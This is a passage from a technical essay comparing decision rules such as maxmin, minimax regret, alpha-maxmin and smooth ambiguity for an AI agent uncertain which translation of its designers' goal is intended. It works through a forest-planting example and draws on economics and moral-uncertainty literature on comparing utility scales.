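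If every translation gets equal weight, the smooth rule is as sensitive as expected value to how the agent counts translations. For example, splitting "individual" into five similar definitions stops the planting. The agent can avoid this by dividing the original weight on "individual" among the five definitions, but it must first recognise that they are variants of one translation.

AI safety forums contain informal versions of the rule. The soft minimum that a commenter suggested to Taylor is usually written as -(1/λ) ln Σ exp(-λx), where the sum runs over an option's values x under the different translations. It ranks options exactly as the equal-weight exponential rule does. Armstrong's sum of logarithms is also a smooth rule with equal weights, with φ(x) = log(c + x). The curvature of φ is 1/(c + x), so the agent becomes less cautious as outcomes improve. With c = 1, raising the gain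 from 10 to 10,000 increases the share from 0.2 to 0.25 instead of nearly eliminating it.

These proposals are attractive partly because the agent keeps making improvements that help one translation and harm none. A maxmin agent may be indifferent to them. If a job adds 10 to T1 and leaves T2 at 0, the worst value is still 0, but the score rises under any smooth rule that gives T1 some weight.

### An adversary who pays to change the weights

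With an exponential φ, the smooth rule is also a softened form of maxmin. Let x be an option's value under each translation. Converting its smooth score back into units of value gives the sure value the agent considers equally good, and this equals a minimum over alternative weights q:

-(1/λ) ln E_μ[exp(-λx)] = min over q of {E_q[x] + KL(q‖μ)/λ}.

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which de Blanc used to compare models. Here it measures how far q is from μ. To prove the identity, let Z = E_μ[exp(-λx)], and let q* be the weights obtained by multiplying each weight in μ by exp(-λx) and dividing by Z. For any q, the expression in braces equals KL(q‖q*)/λ - (1/λ) ln Z. KL(q‖q*) is never negative and is 0 only when q = q*, so the minimum is at q = q*.

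We can imagine an adversary who picks the weights to make the option look as bad as possible, but must add 1/λ to the option's value for each unit of divergence from μ. If λ is close to 0, diverging adds so much that the adversary leaves μ unchanged, which gives expected value. If λ is very large, the adversary can put nearly all the weight on the worst translation while adding little, which gives maxmin.

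In the forest example with equal weights and λ = 0.5, the adversary responds to full effort by cutting the weight on T1 from 0.5 to 0.002. The plan then scores -0.62, worse than doing nothing. At the best share of effort, 0.27, the adversary cuts the weight to exactly 1/6, where the plan's expected value is 0. The agent's score of 0.49 therefore consists entirely of the adversary's penalty for changing the weight. A maxmin agent with weights from 0.3 to 0.7 faces an adversary who can choose any weight in that range without penalty, but none outside it.

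*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) uses this interpretation to connect smooth ambiguity with statistical methods that guard against errors in an estimated distribution, and describes smooth preferences as a less extreme version of maxmin. The penalty depends on φ. According to *Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity* (2026), the penalty for a logarithmic φ is the exponential of a relative entropy (Kullback-Leibler divergence). Tomasz Strzalecki's *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* shows that when φ applies directly to the utility in each state, as it does here if the translations are the states, the score can be written as a minimum of expected value plus a separate penalty on the weights only if φ is linear or exponential.

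An agent may distrust its model of the forest as well as its weights on translations. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (Hashidate, 2026) studies a decision maker with one entropy penalty for departing from each model and another for departing from the weights on models. The two penalties combine into one exponential criterion if and only if their coefficients are equal. Designers who want the agent to be more cautious about the meaning of "tree" than about whether aspen will survive would need to keep the penalties separate.

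### Epstein's challenge to the separation

*A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference* (2010), by the economist Larry Epstein, disputes the separation of belief from attitude using a thought experiment with two urns. The first, the construction urn, holds three balls, one labelled r and the others each labelled b or g in an unknown combination. A draw from it determines the contents of the second urn, which always has one red ball. The other two balls in the second urn are one blue and one green if the draw is r, both blue if b, and both green if g.

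Someone averse to ambiguity would probably show the pattern from Ellsberg's three-colour urn when betting on the second urn. Epstein sees no reason why the same person would not also show it when betting on the labels in the construction urn. But the axiom on second-order acts rules the pattern out there, because it requires expected utility for bets on the labels. Epstein adds that the labels are, if anything, more ambiguous, because the chance of drawing b could be 0, while the chance of drawing blue is at least 1/9.

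A variation tests whether an agent can carry φ from one problem to another. The construction urn now holds 90 balls, 30 of them labelled r. In one scenario, the person knows nothing about the other 60. In another, the person learns that at least 20 are labelled b and at least 20 g. A bet on blue should be worth more in the better-informed scenario. But the person has no reason to favour b over g in either scenario, so μ gives each label a weight of one third in both. Only a change in φ could explain the difference in value. Epstein concludes that economists cannot measure someone's ambiguity aversion with urns and then use the result to explain that person's investments.

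Epstein also supposes that the person learns the exact composition of the construction urn and that it matches their μ. Blue and red now each have a known one-in-three chance. If μ and φ stay the same, the person still prefers red, which Epstein regards as a mistake in handling known probabilities.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein left out part of what the person knows. In their version, the construction urn has six balls, two of them labelled r. A state of the world specifies both draws, and μ gives weights to the urn's five possible compositions, under which the chance of drawing blue is 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 4/9 or 5/9. Learning that there is at least one b and one g rules out the lowest and highest chances, so the spread shrinks and a bet on blue becomes more valuable, with no change in φ. A person who learns the exact composition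 puts all the weight on it and maximises expected utility. The expected pattern also appears in bets on both urns.

Epstein had anticipated this answer and objected that no behaviour could refute the axiom on second-order acts if one can always enlarge the set of states. Klibanoff and colleagues respond that the states should include whatever information the person has, and that one can decide what to include before seeing any choices.

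Their reply resolves the urn examples, but it also shows that the result depends heavily on how the agent models its uncertainty. Suppose the forest agent thinks the chance that its designers meant stems is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal weights. If it treats the meaning of "tree" as an ordinary uncertain event, it averages over T1 and T2 before applying φ. The full plan is then worth 0.4 or 7.6, depending on which chance is correct. Both values are positive, so the agent commits fully for every λ. If it instead applies φ to each translation separately, the overall weight on T1 is one half, and the agent puts in 27% of its effort when λ = 0.5. Designers would have to choose between these formulations, and the agent's evidence about trees would not help them.

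### Hedging between independent doubts

Epstein's other thought experiment has two urns, each holding 50 balls that are red or blue. Two unconnected people chose the proportions, which the person betting doesn't know. The person can bet on red from the first urn, bet on red from the second, or let a fair coin decide between them. Epstein argues that the coin adds nothing, because the urns are unrelated and one bet does not hedge the other. The person should still prefer a coin toss between red and blue from the same urn, which guarantees a one-in-two chance of winning, to a toss between bets on different urns. Epstein proves that no smooth rule with a concave φ allows both attitudes, although maxmin does.

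Klibanoff and colleagues accept the proof but disagree about the coin. They say that choosing by coin halves the person's exposure to each urn, much as buying two unrelated shares reduces an investor's risk. They cite an experiment by Robin Cubitt, Gijs van de Kuilen and Sujoy Mukerji, which found that ambiguity aversion was associated with preferring such mixtures. Alpha-maxmin gives the mixture no advantage, because it considers only the worst case, in which both urns are unfavourable, and the best, in which both are favourable.

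The difference matters to an agent with several unclear words in its instructions. Suppose the forest agent is also unsure whether "forest" includes a neighbouring orchard. Planting there is worth +10 if it does and -2 if it does not. Suppose also that the meaning of "forest" is independent of the meaning of "tree". With equal weights and λ = 0.5, the agent puts 27% of its effort into cloning and another 27% into the orchard. If both jobs depended on the meaning of "tree" in the same way, it would put 27% into the two combined. A maxmin agent that allowed every weighting would do neither job in either case.

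### Weights as beliefs about something observable

Epstein's criticism left open what ordinary choices could reveal about μ and φ. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, answer this without using bets on distributions. They treat each distribution as a possible law governing events, and μ as a prior over those laws. The set of laws must be identifiable, which means that there is a function k from states of the world to laws such that, for every law p in the set,

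p({ω : k(ω) = p}) = 1.

A complete enough description of what happened would therefore reveal the true law almost surely. For example, k could give the long-run frequency of heads for a repeatedly tossed coin, or the contents of an urn if someone can check them afterwards.

The main axiom concerns events that satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle. If two options have the same outcome when such an event does not happen, the agent's preference between them does not depend on what that outcome is. The same holds for options that share an outcome when the event does happen. Denti and Pomatto interpret these events as the hypotheses the agent has in mind. Under the axiom, if the agent prefers f to g given every such hypothesis, mixing both with the same third option must not reverse the preference. Adding five standard axioms implies that the agent follows an identifiable smooth rule. Its choices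 then determine μ uniquely and φ up to a change of zero and unit, unless φ is linear.

The *Supplement to "Model and Predictive Uncertainty"* (2022) shows that maxmin has no comparable result. One can replace a maxmin agent's set of laws with a very different identifiable set and adjust the agent's priors so that every choice stays the same.

The smooth result does not directly cover two translations, because it requires a prior that gives every individual law zero weight. Ozbek works with finitely many states, and derives the standard smooth rule when the agent's choices reveal at least three separate groups of states, each corresponding to one law. An agent with only T1 and T2 would have two groups, so it would not meet this condition.

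### When no observation reveals the correct translation

Identifiability is a much more serious problem for the forest agent, because T1 and T2 may agree about everything it could observe. Denti and Pomatto note in their supplement that identifiability is necessary for any estimator to eventually find the truth. Without it, ordinary Bayesian updating would leave p at one half for ever.

The agent could make the translations formally identifiable by adding "what the designers meant" to its description of each state. The function k would then return this entry, as it returns the contents of an urn. But someone can open an urn to settle a bet on its contents. If nobody can establish what the designers meant, nobody can settle a bet on it, and the agent's choices between such bets cannot provide evidence about μ. The agent could still apply the formula, but Denti and Pomatto's method could not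 recover its parts.

Klibanoff and colleagues suggest a partial solution in their working paper. The weights can be put on verifiable events, such as a particular expert turning out to be the best informed, rather than on statements about which distribution is right. This works as long as the person would use a particular distribution after learning that the event happened. For the forest agent, the event could be that the designers choose stems after someone explains aspen to them. The weight on T1 would then be an ordinary belief about an answer that the agent could in principle obtain. This fails if the designers are unreachable, or if their answer would depend on the question's phrasing.

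Denti and Pomatto acknowledge that a decision maker facing an unfamiliar problem may have no idea what facts would resolve its doubt, and they suggest that maxmin may then be less demanding. A forest agent that cannot say what would make T1 correct is in this position.

The agent could still use the smooth rule by treating μ as a starting point it does not fully trust. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, note that aversion to uncertainty about the prior can sometimes motivate smooth ambiguity. The adversary's penalty for moving away from μ fits this interpretation and requires no observation that would reveal the correct translation. However, λ then reflects both how unreliable μ is and how much the agent dislikes that unreliability. Designers with poorer grounds for their weights might raise λ even if their attitude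 to ambiguity had not changed.

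## The four rules side by side: action permitted and value given up

The cloning plan gains 10 if the designers meant stems (T1) and loses 2 if they meant individuals (T2). The table below compares the agent's choice under each of the four rules, with λ = 0.5 for the smooth rule. Maxmin and alpha-maxmin are applied over every weighting of the translations. Average value forfeited is the expected value of the best option minus that of the chosen option, at the stated weight on T1. It is 1 less than the average regret, because the agent could recover that 1 only by learning which translation is right.

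| Rule | Share of effort, weight 0.5 on T1 | Average value forfeited | Largest regret | Share of effort, weight 0.1 on T1 | Average value forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth, λ = 0.5 | 0.27 | 2.93 | 7.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Alpha-maxmin, α below 0.83 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |

With equal weights, the rules that permit more action also give up less value on average. When the weight on T1 is 0.1, the plan loses 0.8 on average and the best choice is to do nothing. The smooth rule then permits no planting, but minimax regret and alpha-maxmin still recommend the same effort because they do not use the weight. Minimax regret happens to give up 0.67 in both cases. Whatever the weight, it gives up at most 1.67, its largest regret, while maxmin can give up as much as 10.

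Maxmin can also reject a change that almost everyone wants. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how well off people are under the present policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and what proportion prefer a new one. The planner does not know how much anyone would gain or lose. Those in favour might gain almost nothing, and those against might lose everything. The lowest possible average welfare under the new policy is therefore below the present average even if 99% of people prefer it, so maxmin keeps the present policy. Minimax regret adopts the new one if the proportion in favour exceeds the present average welfare. If that average is 0.6, a 70% majority is enough.

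### Five options and four different choices

The rules can also disagree about which of several plans to adopt. Suppose the forest agent can do nothing or carry out only one of four planting schemes, from the small scheme C to the very large scheme H.

| Option | Value under T1 | Value under T2 | Regret under T1 | Regret under T2 | Average value forfeited, equal weights | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
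| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 20 | 2 | 5.5 | none |
| C | 2 | 2 | 18 | 0 | 3.5 | maxmin |
| S | 6 | 1 | 14 | 1 | 2 | smooth, λ = 0.3 |
| M | 11 | -1 | 9 | 3 | 0.5 | minimax regret |
| H | 20 | -9 | 0 | 11 | 0 | alpha-maxmin, α = 0.5 |

None of the rules selects doing nothing, because C is better than doing nothing under both translations. None of the four schemes is better than another under both translations. Manski points out that a decision maker in this position can call a choice reasonable but not optimal.

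In *minimax as an approach to reduced impact ai*, Jessica Taylor wanted a guarantee that no candidate utility function scores lower than it would after a shutdown. Maxmin is more cautious here than that guarantee requires. If shutting down is equivalent to doing nothing, both C and S meet the condition, but maxmin still selects C, which gives up 4 under T1 to gain 1 under T2. An agent that maximised its average value among the options meeting the condition would choose S.

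Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, give a similar menu of four options with two states of the world. Maxmin, minimax regret, alpha-maxmin with α = 0 and the paper's own rule, which favors the largest margin over the worst available option in each state, each select a different option. The example depends on the agent being unable to mix options, because minimax regret selects an option worth 2 in one state and 7 in the other, while an even mixture of two other options would be worth 2 and 7.5.

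In the forest menu, each of the four schemes has the highest expected value for some weight on T1, so no mixture of the others is better under both translations. If the agent could divide its effort among schemes, it would put about 65% into M and 35% into H under minimax regret, lowering the largest regret from 9 to 5.8. Under the smooth rule, it would put 92% into S and 8% into C. Its choices under maxmin and alpha-maxmin would not change.

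### How much depends on the settings

Raising α makes the alpha-maxmin agent choose smaller schemes. H scores 20 - 29α, M scores 11 - 12α, S scores 6 - 5α and C always scores 2. The choice moves from H to M at α = 0.53, from M to S at 0.71, and from S to C at 0.80. Under the smooth rule with equal weights, raising λ produces the same switches, at about 0.006, 0.11 and 0.66.

Maxmin and minimax regret have no setting in their basic forms, but they gain one if the designers use weights. For maxmin, the setting is the lowest weight on T1 that the agent allows. For minimax regret, it is the weight on T1's regret divided by the weight on T2's, which equals 1 in the ordinary rule.

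| Scheme chosen | Alpha-maxmin: α | Smooth: λ | Maxmin: lowest weight on T1 | Weighted regret: weight on T1 / weight on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | below 0.53 | below 0.006 | above 0.47 | above 1.22 |
| M | 0.53 to 0.71 | 0.006 to 0.11 | 0.29 to 0.47 | 0.21 to 1.22 |
| S | 0.71 to 0.80 | 0.11 to 0.66 | 0.20 to 0.29 | 0.06 to 0.21 |
| C | above 0.80 | above 0.66 | below 0.20 | below 0.06 |

Any of the four rules can select any of the four schemes with a suitable setting, so the setting can matter more than the rule. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.85 changes the choice from H to C, as would replacing alpha-maxmin with maxmin.

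The rules are this interchangeable partly because no scheme is worth more under T2 than under T1. As a result, maxmin with a lowest weight of 0.2 on T1 gives every scheme the same score as alpha-maxmin with α = 0.8. The two rules can differ when some options do better under T2, as with cloning and thinning. In that case, a maxmin agent whose weights range from below one half to above it hedges, but an alpha-maxmin agent hedges only if α is above 0.5.

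Designers who wanted an agent as cautious as a typical person would still have to choose between H and M from the forest menu. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the investment choices of 154 people, each of whom made 50 decisions involving one known and two unknown probabilities. The median best-fitting α was just above 0.5. Few people were below 0.45 and nearly all were below 0.65, so most would choose H or M, and the switch between the two at 0.53 falls within that range. These figures are biased towards one half, because the paper used the value closest to one half whenever several fitted a person's choices equally well.

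How designers apply weights also matters. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) give each possible state a number from 0 to 1 for how fully it belongs on the list of possibilities. They multiply each state's welfare by this number and then apply a familiar rule. For minimax regret, this gives the same formula as Halpern and Leung's weighted regret.

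They suggest a test for such rules. If an agent chooses the option that is best in some state, giving that state more weight should not make it switch to an option that is worse in that state. Minimax regret and the weighted sum pass this test, but maxmin can fail it. Suppose the forest agent uses maxmin and can choose only C or S, and T2 has a weight of 1. When T1 has a weight of 0.4, the weighted values under T1 and T2 are 0.8 and 2 for C, and 2.4 and 1 for S. The lowest value is 0.8 for C and 1 for S, so the agent chooses S. When T1's weight rises to 0.6, the lowest value for C rises to 1.2 while that for S is still 1, so the agent switches to C, even though T1 favours S.

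Weighted maxmin can also fail to pick out the best option when a translation has a weight of 0. If T2 has no weight, every option in the forest menu has a weighted value of 0 under T2 and at least 0 under T1. All five options then tie at 0, even though H is the best under T1, the only translation left. Limiting the range of probabilities, as in the maxmin column of the table, avoids both problems.

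### Adding translations

The candidate set can be too small or too large. Dominitz and Manski observe that leaving out realistic possibilities will make some options wrongly seem worse than another in every case, while including unrealistic ones will make some options wrongly seem worth considering. In the forest menu, H is better than every other option if T1 is the only translation, and adding T2 makes C, S and M worth considering too.

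Suppose the agent adds a third translation, T3, under which any planting spoils a natural forest. From doing nothing to H, the five options are worth 0, -1, -2, -4 and -8 under T3. Maxmin now recommends doing nothing, because every scheme has a negative worst value. The smooth rule with λ = 0.3 and equal weights moves from S to C, but it stays with S if T3 has a weight of only 0.1 and the other two translations share the rest equally. Minimax regret still selects M, and alpha-maxmin with α = 0.5 still selects H, because T3 changes neither M's largest regret nor H's worst value.

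A maxmin agent that allows every weighting accepts a plan only if every translation favours it, so a longer list of translations makes acceptance less likely. If each translation independently has a 0.9 probability of favouring a plan, the agent accepts it with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, when there are ten translations, and about 0.005 when there are fifty.

But translations of the same goal are unlikely to be independent. Suppose all the translations favour the same 80% of plans, such as planting seedlings, and each has a 50% chance of favouring any other plan. Each translation still favours 90% of plans overall, but all of them favour about 80%, whether there are ten translations or fifty. How much maxmin restricts the agent therefore depends on both the number of translations and how closely they are related.

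The other rules depend on the sizes of the gains and losses. If a plan is worth +10 under nine-tenths of the translations and -2 under the rest, their recommendation is the same as for the cloning plan with a weight of 0.9 on T1, however long the list of translations is.

In practice, a longer list is also likely to contain more extreme values. Suppose a plan's values under the different translations follow a bell curve with a mean of 6.4 and a standard deviation of 5, so that about nine in ten are positive. The table shows typical results.

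| | Ten translations | Fifty translations |
|---|---|---|
| Worst value | -1.3 | -4.8 |
| Best value | 14.1 | 17.6 |
| Share of effort, maxmin | 0 | 0 |
| Share of effort, smooth with λ = 0.5 | 1 | about 0.6 |
| Share of effort, minimax regret | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Alpha-maxmin commits fully if α is below | 0.92 | 0.78 |

Maxmin permits no action in either case. The other three rules permit less as the list grows. Minimax regret and the smooth rule reduce the effort gradually, while an alpha-maxmin agent with α = 0.85 goes from full effort to none. An expected-value maximiser with equal weights would commit fully in both cases, because the average is still 6.4.

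An agent can limit the effect of a far-fetched translation by giving it no more weight than a related, more plausible one. Anderson and Zachary describe planners who choose a few core scenarios and assume that each extreme variant is no more probable than the core scenario it came from. Suppose the agent adds a variant of T1 that counts only stems of certain species, and the cloning plan is worth -6 under it. Maxmin would normally score the plan at -6. If the variant can't have more weight than T1, the worst weighting of the two is an even split, which averages 2. The plan's worst case is then -2 again, its value under T2.

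Leaving out a translation can matter as much as adding one. When a decision consists of setting a few quantities, a handful of extreme scenarios usually determines the minimax regret choice, as in the British electricity example. Anderson and Zachary show that this need not hold for indivisible projects. In their example, a planner faces five scenarios and may accept any combination of three projects. Minimax regret rejects all three when the planner considers every scenario. If the planner drops any one scenario, the rule accepts at least one project, and the combination depends on which scenario is missing. An agent that overlooked a single translation could therefore go ahead with projects it would otherwise refuse.

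### When caution pays

So far, caution has seemed to give up a lot of value because the possible losses were small compared with the gains. Suppose instead that the agent could clear the last stand of seed-grown trees, whose genetic variety exists nowhere else, and plant cloned aspen. The plan is worth +10 under T1 and -1,000 under T2, and nobody can undo it. Its expected value is positive only if the weight on T1 is above 1,000/1,010, or about 0.990.

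If the agent puts a weight of 0.995 on T1, the plan is worth 4.95 on average, and an expected-value maximiser clears the whole stand. An agent using maxmin leaves the stand alone, as does one using alpha-maxmin with any α above 0.01. The agent puts in 1% of the effort under minimax regret and about 0.1% under the smooth rule with λ = 0.5. If even a little clearing would destroy the stand's value, the agent can't carry out only part of the plan, and it rejects the plan under these two rules as well.

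Refusing the plan gives up 4.95 on average if the weight of 0.995 is right, but avoids an average loss of 10.2 if the weight should have been 0.98. An agent that has no evidence favouring either translation can't tell which of these weights is right. The cautious rules do well here because they don't depend on such a precise weight.

A supporter of expected value could reply that the agent should use a more careful weight. *bayesianism versus conservatism versus goodhart*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues more generally that anyone who takes the minimum over several utility functions needs a good reason to think this will work. If they have one, they can build it into a weighted average, which also lets them trade caution against other gains. In the forest example, the designers could lower the weight on T1 to 0.98. The agent would then leave the old trees alone but still accept the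 original cloning plan, which maxmin rejects.

This works if the designers know which loss to guard against. The post accepts that a problem remains if the utility functions omit something important, and cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that a system optimising for only some of the relevant variables will often push the others to extreme values. Neither a minimum nor an average over T1 and T2 protects something that both translations leave out.

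Dominitz and Manski represent this possibility with a residual state, meaning "none of the above". The decision maker does not know each option's value in this state, but may be able to bound the difference between two options. Suppose the forest agent is choosing between schemes C and M. With T1 and T2 alone, the largest regret is 9 for C and 3 for M, so minimax regret selects M. The agent then adds a residual translation with a weight of 0.1, under which C is better than M by an unknown amount. Minimax regret switches to C if that amount could be 90 or more, because M's regret could then reach at least 0.1 × 90 = 9, which is C's largest regret.

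The weighted sum needs a stronger assumption. If T1 and T2 each have a weight of 1, M is ahead of C by 6. The agent can be sure that C is better overall only if C's advantage under the residual translation is at least 60. If the advantage could be anywhere from 0 to 90, the agent can't tell from the sum which scheme is better.

Dominitz and Manski connect this reasoning with the precautionary principle, which favours options that are unlikely to produce unpleasant surprises. Their example is climate policy, where warming might exceed the forecasts of every existing model. Cutting emissions quickly may then be the safe option, although it involves more action than cutting them gradually. Similarly, leaving the forest alone is cautious only if doing nothing is safe under the translations the agent has not thought of.

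## What each rule assumes about comparing translations

The comparisons so far assume that +10 under T1 and -2 under T2 are on the same scale, but neither translation defines a common scale. Because the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, the agent can replace every T2 value x with kx + c, for any positive k and any c, without changing any of T2's rankings. But this replacement can change whether a plan is worse under T2 than under T1.

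*intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*, a LessWrong post, points out that an agent unsure of its own utility function can't just weight the candidate functions by their probabilities and add them up. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* likens this to averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. The problem affects each of the four rules differently.

### Moving the zero and changing the unit

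Suppose the agent adds 5 to every T2 value, including that of the status quo. Effort a is then worth 10a under T1 and 5 - 2a under T2. The lower of the two values is highest where they are equal, at a = 5/12, so a maxmin agent that previously put no effort into cloning now puts in 42%. With equal weights and λ = 0.5, the smooth agent's share rises from 27% to 68%. The minimax regret agent's share stays at 83%.

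Suppose instead that the agent multiplies every T2 value by 10, so that the whole plan is worth -20 under T2. Under minimax regret, setting 10(1 - a) equal to 20a now gives a share of one third. The smooth agent stops planting, because the plan's average value is now negative. The maxmin agent still plants nothing.

| Rule | Original share | T2 plus 5 | T2 times 10 | What the agent must compare across translations |
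|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 | 1 | 0 | differences |
| Maxmin | 0 | 0.42 | 0 | levels, sometimes differences |
| Minimax regret | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 | differences |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | both |
| Alpha-maxmin, α = 0.9 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 | both |
| Smooth, λ = 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0 | both |

Since c is added to every option, it cancels out of regret, while k multiplies every regret under T2. Minimax regret therefore requires the agent to compare differences in value across translations, but not levels. The same is true of expected value, because adding c to T2 changes every option's average by the same amount. In both rules, k works like a weight. Under weighted regret, for example, multiplying T2's values by 10 has the same effect as multiplying its weight by 10, so the weights don't determine how much each translation counts until the designers fix the units.

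Maxmin with every weighting allowed depends on how levels of value compare across translations. To choose among indivisible options, the agent must know whether one option is worse under T1 than another is under T2, but not by how much. The plan's share stays at 0 in the second test only because multiplying a number by 10 can't change its sign. In the earlier menu of five options, scheme C was worth 2 under both translations, and scheme S was worth 6 under T1 and 1 under T2. Multiplying the T2 values by 10 raises the worst value of S from 1 to 6, while C's stays at 2, so the maxmin agent switches from C to S.

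A maxmin agent that can divide its effort, or that limits its weights, must also compare differences. With weights on T1 from 0.3 to 0.7, the second test lowers the whole plan's worst expected value from 1.6 to -11, and the agent switches from full effort to none. Alpha-maxmin always requires both comparisons, because the agent must find the worst and best values and then add them in fixed proportions.

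Under the smooth rule with an exponential φ, T2 contributes -(1 - p) exp(-λx) to an option's score. After a shift of c, the contribution is

-(1 - p) exp(-λ(x + c)) = -[(1 - p) exp(-λc)] exp(-λx).

The shift therefore has the same effect as multiplying T2's weight by exp(-λc). When c = 5 and λ = 0.5, the factor is about 0.08, so the agent behaves as if its weight on T1 had risen from 0.5 to 0.92. An observer could not tell from its choices whether it had become nearly sure that its designers meant stems or had only moved the zero point of T2's scale. λ also depends on the unit. Multiplying both translations by 10 changes nothing under the other three rules, but under the smooth rule it is equivalent to raising λ from 0.5 to 5, which cuts the share from 0.27 to 0.03.

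These choices of scale can determine the result. Raising T2 by c makes the maxmin share c/12 for any c from 0 to 12, so designers could get any share they liked by moving T2's zero. Multiplying T2 by k makes the minimax regret share 10/(10 + 2k), which can be anything between 0 and 1.

### When payoffs do not overlap

Puppe and Schlag found that, even with a common scale, the axioms behind maxmin and minimax regret single out those rules only if the payoffs possible in different states overlap. Suppose the only possible payoffs are 0 and 1 in a recession, and 10, 20 and 25 in a boom. One act gives 0 in the recession and 20 in the boom, and another gives 1 in the recession and 10 in the boom. Maxmin selects the second act, and with these payoffs it always ignores the boom. But a decision maker who always ignores the recession, and so picks the first act, satisfies the same axioms.

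This happens because only the symmetry axiom connects one state with another. It requires preferences to stay the same when two states swap labels, and they can swap only if the same payoffs are possible in both. Puppe and Schlag therefore require that there be two outcomes, one better than the other, such that every state has an outcome at least as bad as the worse one and an outcome at least as good as the better one. Ranges that touch at a single payoff do not meet this condition.

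When the condition holds, Puppe and Schlag use certainty-independence to mix every act with the same constant act until all the payoffs lie between the two shared outcomes. They then set those outcomes to 0 and 1 and apply Milnor's original proof. Minimax regret requires the overlap too, even though it compares only payoff differences, because its axioms also rely on symmetry.

In the forest, the cloning plan is worth between 0 and 10 under T1 and between -2 and 0 under T2. These ranges share only the value 0, so the condition would fail if the plan were the only thing the agent could do. Adding the option of thinning the clonal groves, worth -2 under T1 and +10 under T2, makes the ranges overlap. But lowering every T2 value by 100 would remove the overlap. The agent must therefore justify where it sets zero under each translation before it can appeal to the axioms.

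### Conventions for fixing a scale

The simplest convention is to give the status quo a value of 0 under every translation, as Taylor did with shutdown. This fixes levels but not units. It is enough for a maxmin agent that allows every weighting and only has to accept or reject a plan, since its decision depends on whether each value is positive or negative. But the agent then judges a plan by its worst change from the status quo, not its worst outcome. A forest that is already in a terrible state under T2 and an excellent one under T1 scores 0 under both.

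Designers also have to decide what counts as doing nothing. Suppose that, without the agent, seedlings will gradually replace an old clonal grove, leaving the number of stems unchanged but raising the forest's value under T2 by 3. If the zero is the future forest without the agent, the maxmin agent does no cloning and the smooth agent spends 27% of its effort on it. If the zero is today's forest, every T2 value is 3 higher, and the maxmin agent spends 25% of its effort on cloning and the smooth agent 52%. Other baselines have similar problems. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* considers measuring each utility function from the results of a random policy, but notes that "random policy" is not well defined.

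Designers could also fix the unit by giving every translation the same best and worst values. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed this for moral theories, by analogy with giving every voter an equal vote. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets the resulting unit as the most that someone with a given utility function would pay to take over the decisions from an opponent with the opposite goal. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* questions why the worst possible outcome should matter, and warns that counting it may expose the agent to extortion.

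With equal ranges, the cloning plan is worth a under T1 and 1 - a under T2. Maxmin, minimax regret and the smooth rule with equal weights then all give a = 0.5. They would even if the gain were 10,000, because equalizing the ranges discards the sizes of the gains and losses.

Equalising the ranges also makes a maxmin agent's choice depend on options it rejects. With all five options on the menu, the agent chooses scheme M. Without H, the largest scheme, it chooses S, because H had set the bottom of T2's range and the top of T1's. Designers could avoid this by using the range over all possible options, but some theories have no best or worst option. A count of trees, for example, has no obvious upper limit.

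In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that equal ranges give too much influence to theories that sort actions into just two classes. They imagine someone who could save her family by lying to a murderer, and who is unsure whether to accept an absolute ban on lying or a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value. If the lower limit is the badness of forcing 10 billion people to live in agony, equal ranges make lying as bad under the ban as causing that agony is under utilitarianism. Under equal ranges, she should therefore not lie, even if she gives the ban only a one in a hundred million chance of being correct.

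MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the theories' variances. A theory's variance is the average squared distance of the values it gives the options from their mean. They picture each theory as a point in a space with one axis for every option. A theory that values all options equally has no influence on the decision, and a theory's distance from the nearest theory of this kind is proportional to the square root of its variance. Theories with equal variances therefore have what MacAskill and colleagues call "equal say".

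This method depends on how the agent counts options. In one of their examples, two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. Splitting one option into two versions with no morally relevant difference changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so equalising them again reduces the second theory's influence. Their remedy is to give every option a size and divide the original option's size between the two versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* doubts that there is a principled way to choose these sizes.

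### The dispute over comparing moral theories

MacAskill and colleagues recommend equal variances only when there is no fact about how two theories compare. Philosophers disagree about whether there ever is such a fact. Sceptics argue that a moral theory consists of a ranking of options and lotteries, which contains no information about any other theory's unit. Even closely related theories can be hard to compare. Prioritarianism gives more weight than utilitarianism does to helping the badly off relative to the well off. It could be utilitarianism with extra concern for the badly off or with reduced concern for the well off, and its ranking would be the same either way.

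Brian Hedden, one of the sceptics, adds that natural-looking comparisons can have absurd results. Suppose one unit of total wellbeing under total utilitarianism is worth the same as one unit of average wellbeing under average utilitarianism. Someone unsure between the two theories should then raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion, even if this halves average happiness, unless they are more than 99.99999999% confident in average utilitarianism.

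MacAskill and colleagues reply that some comparisons are obvious. Suppose two forms of utilitarianism agree about people, but only the second also counts animals. A human life seems to have the same value under both. If an animal's life is worth half a human's, a world with 100 people and 800 animals is worth 100 under the first theory and 500 under the second. Equalising the ranges would make each person worth only a fifth as much under the second theory, because it also counts animals.

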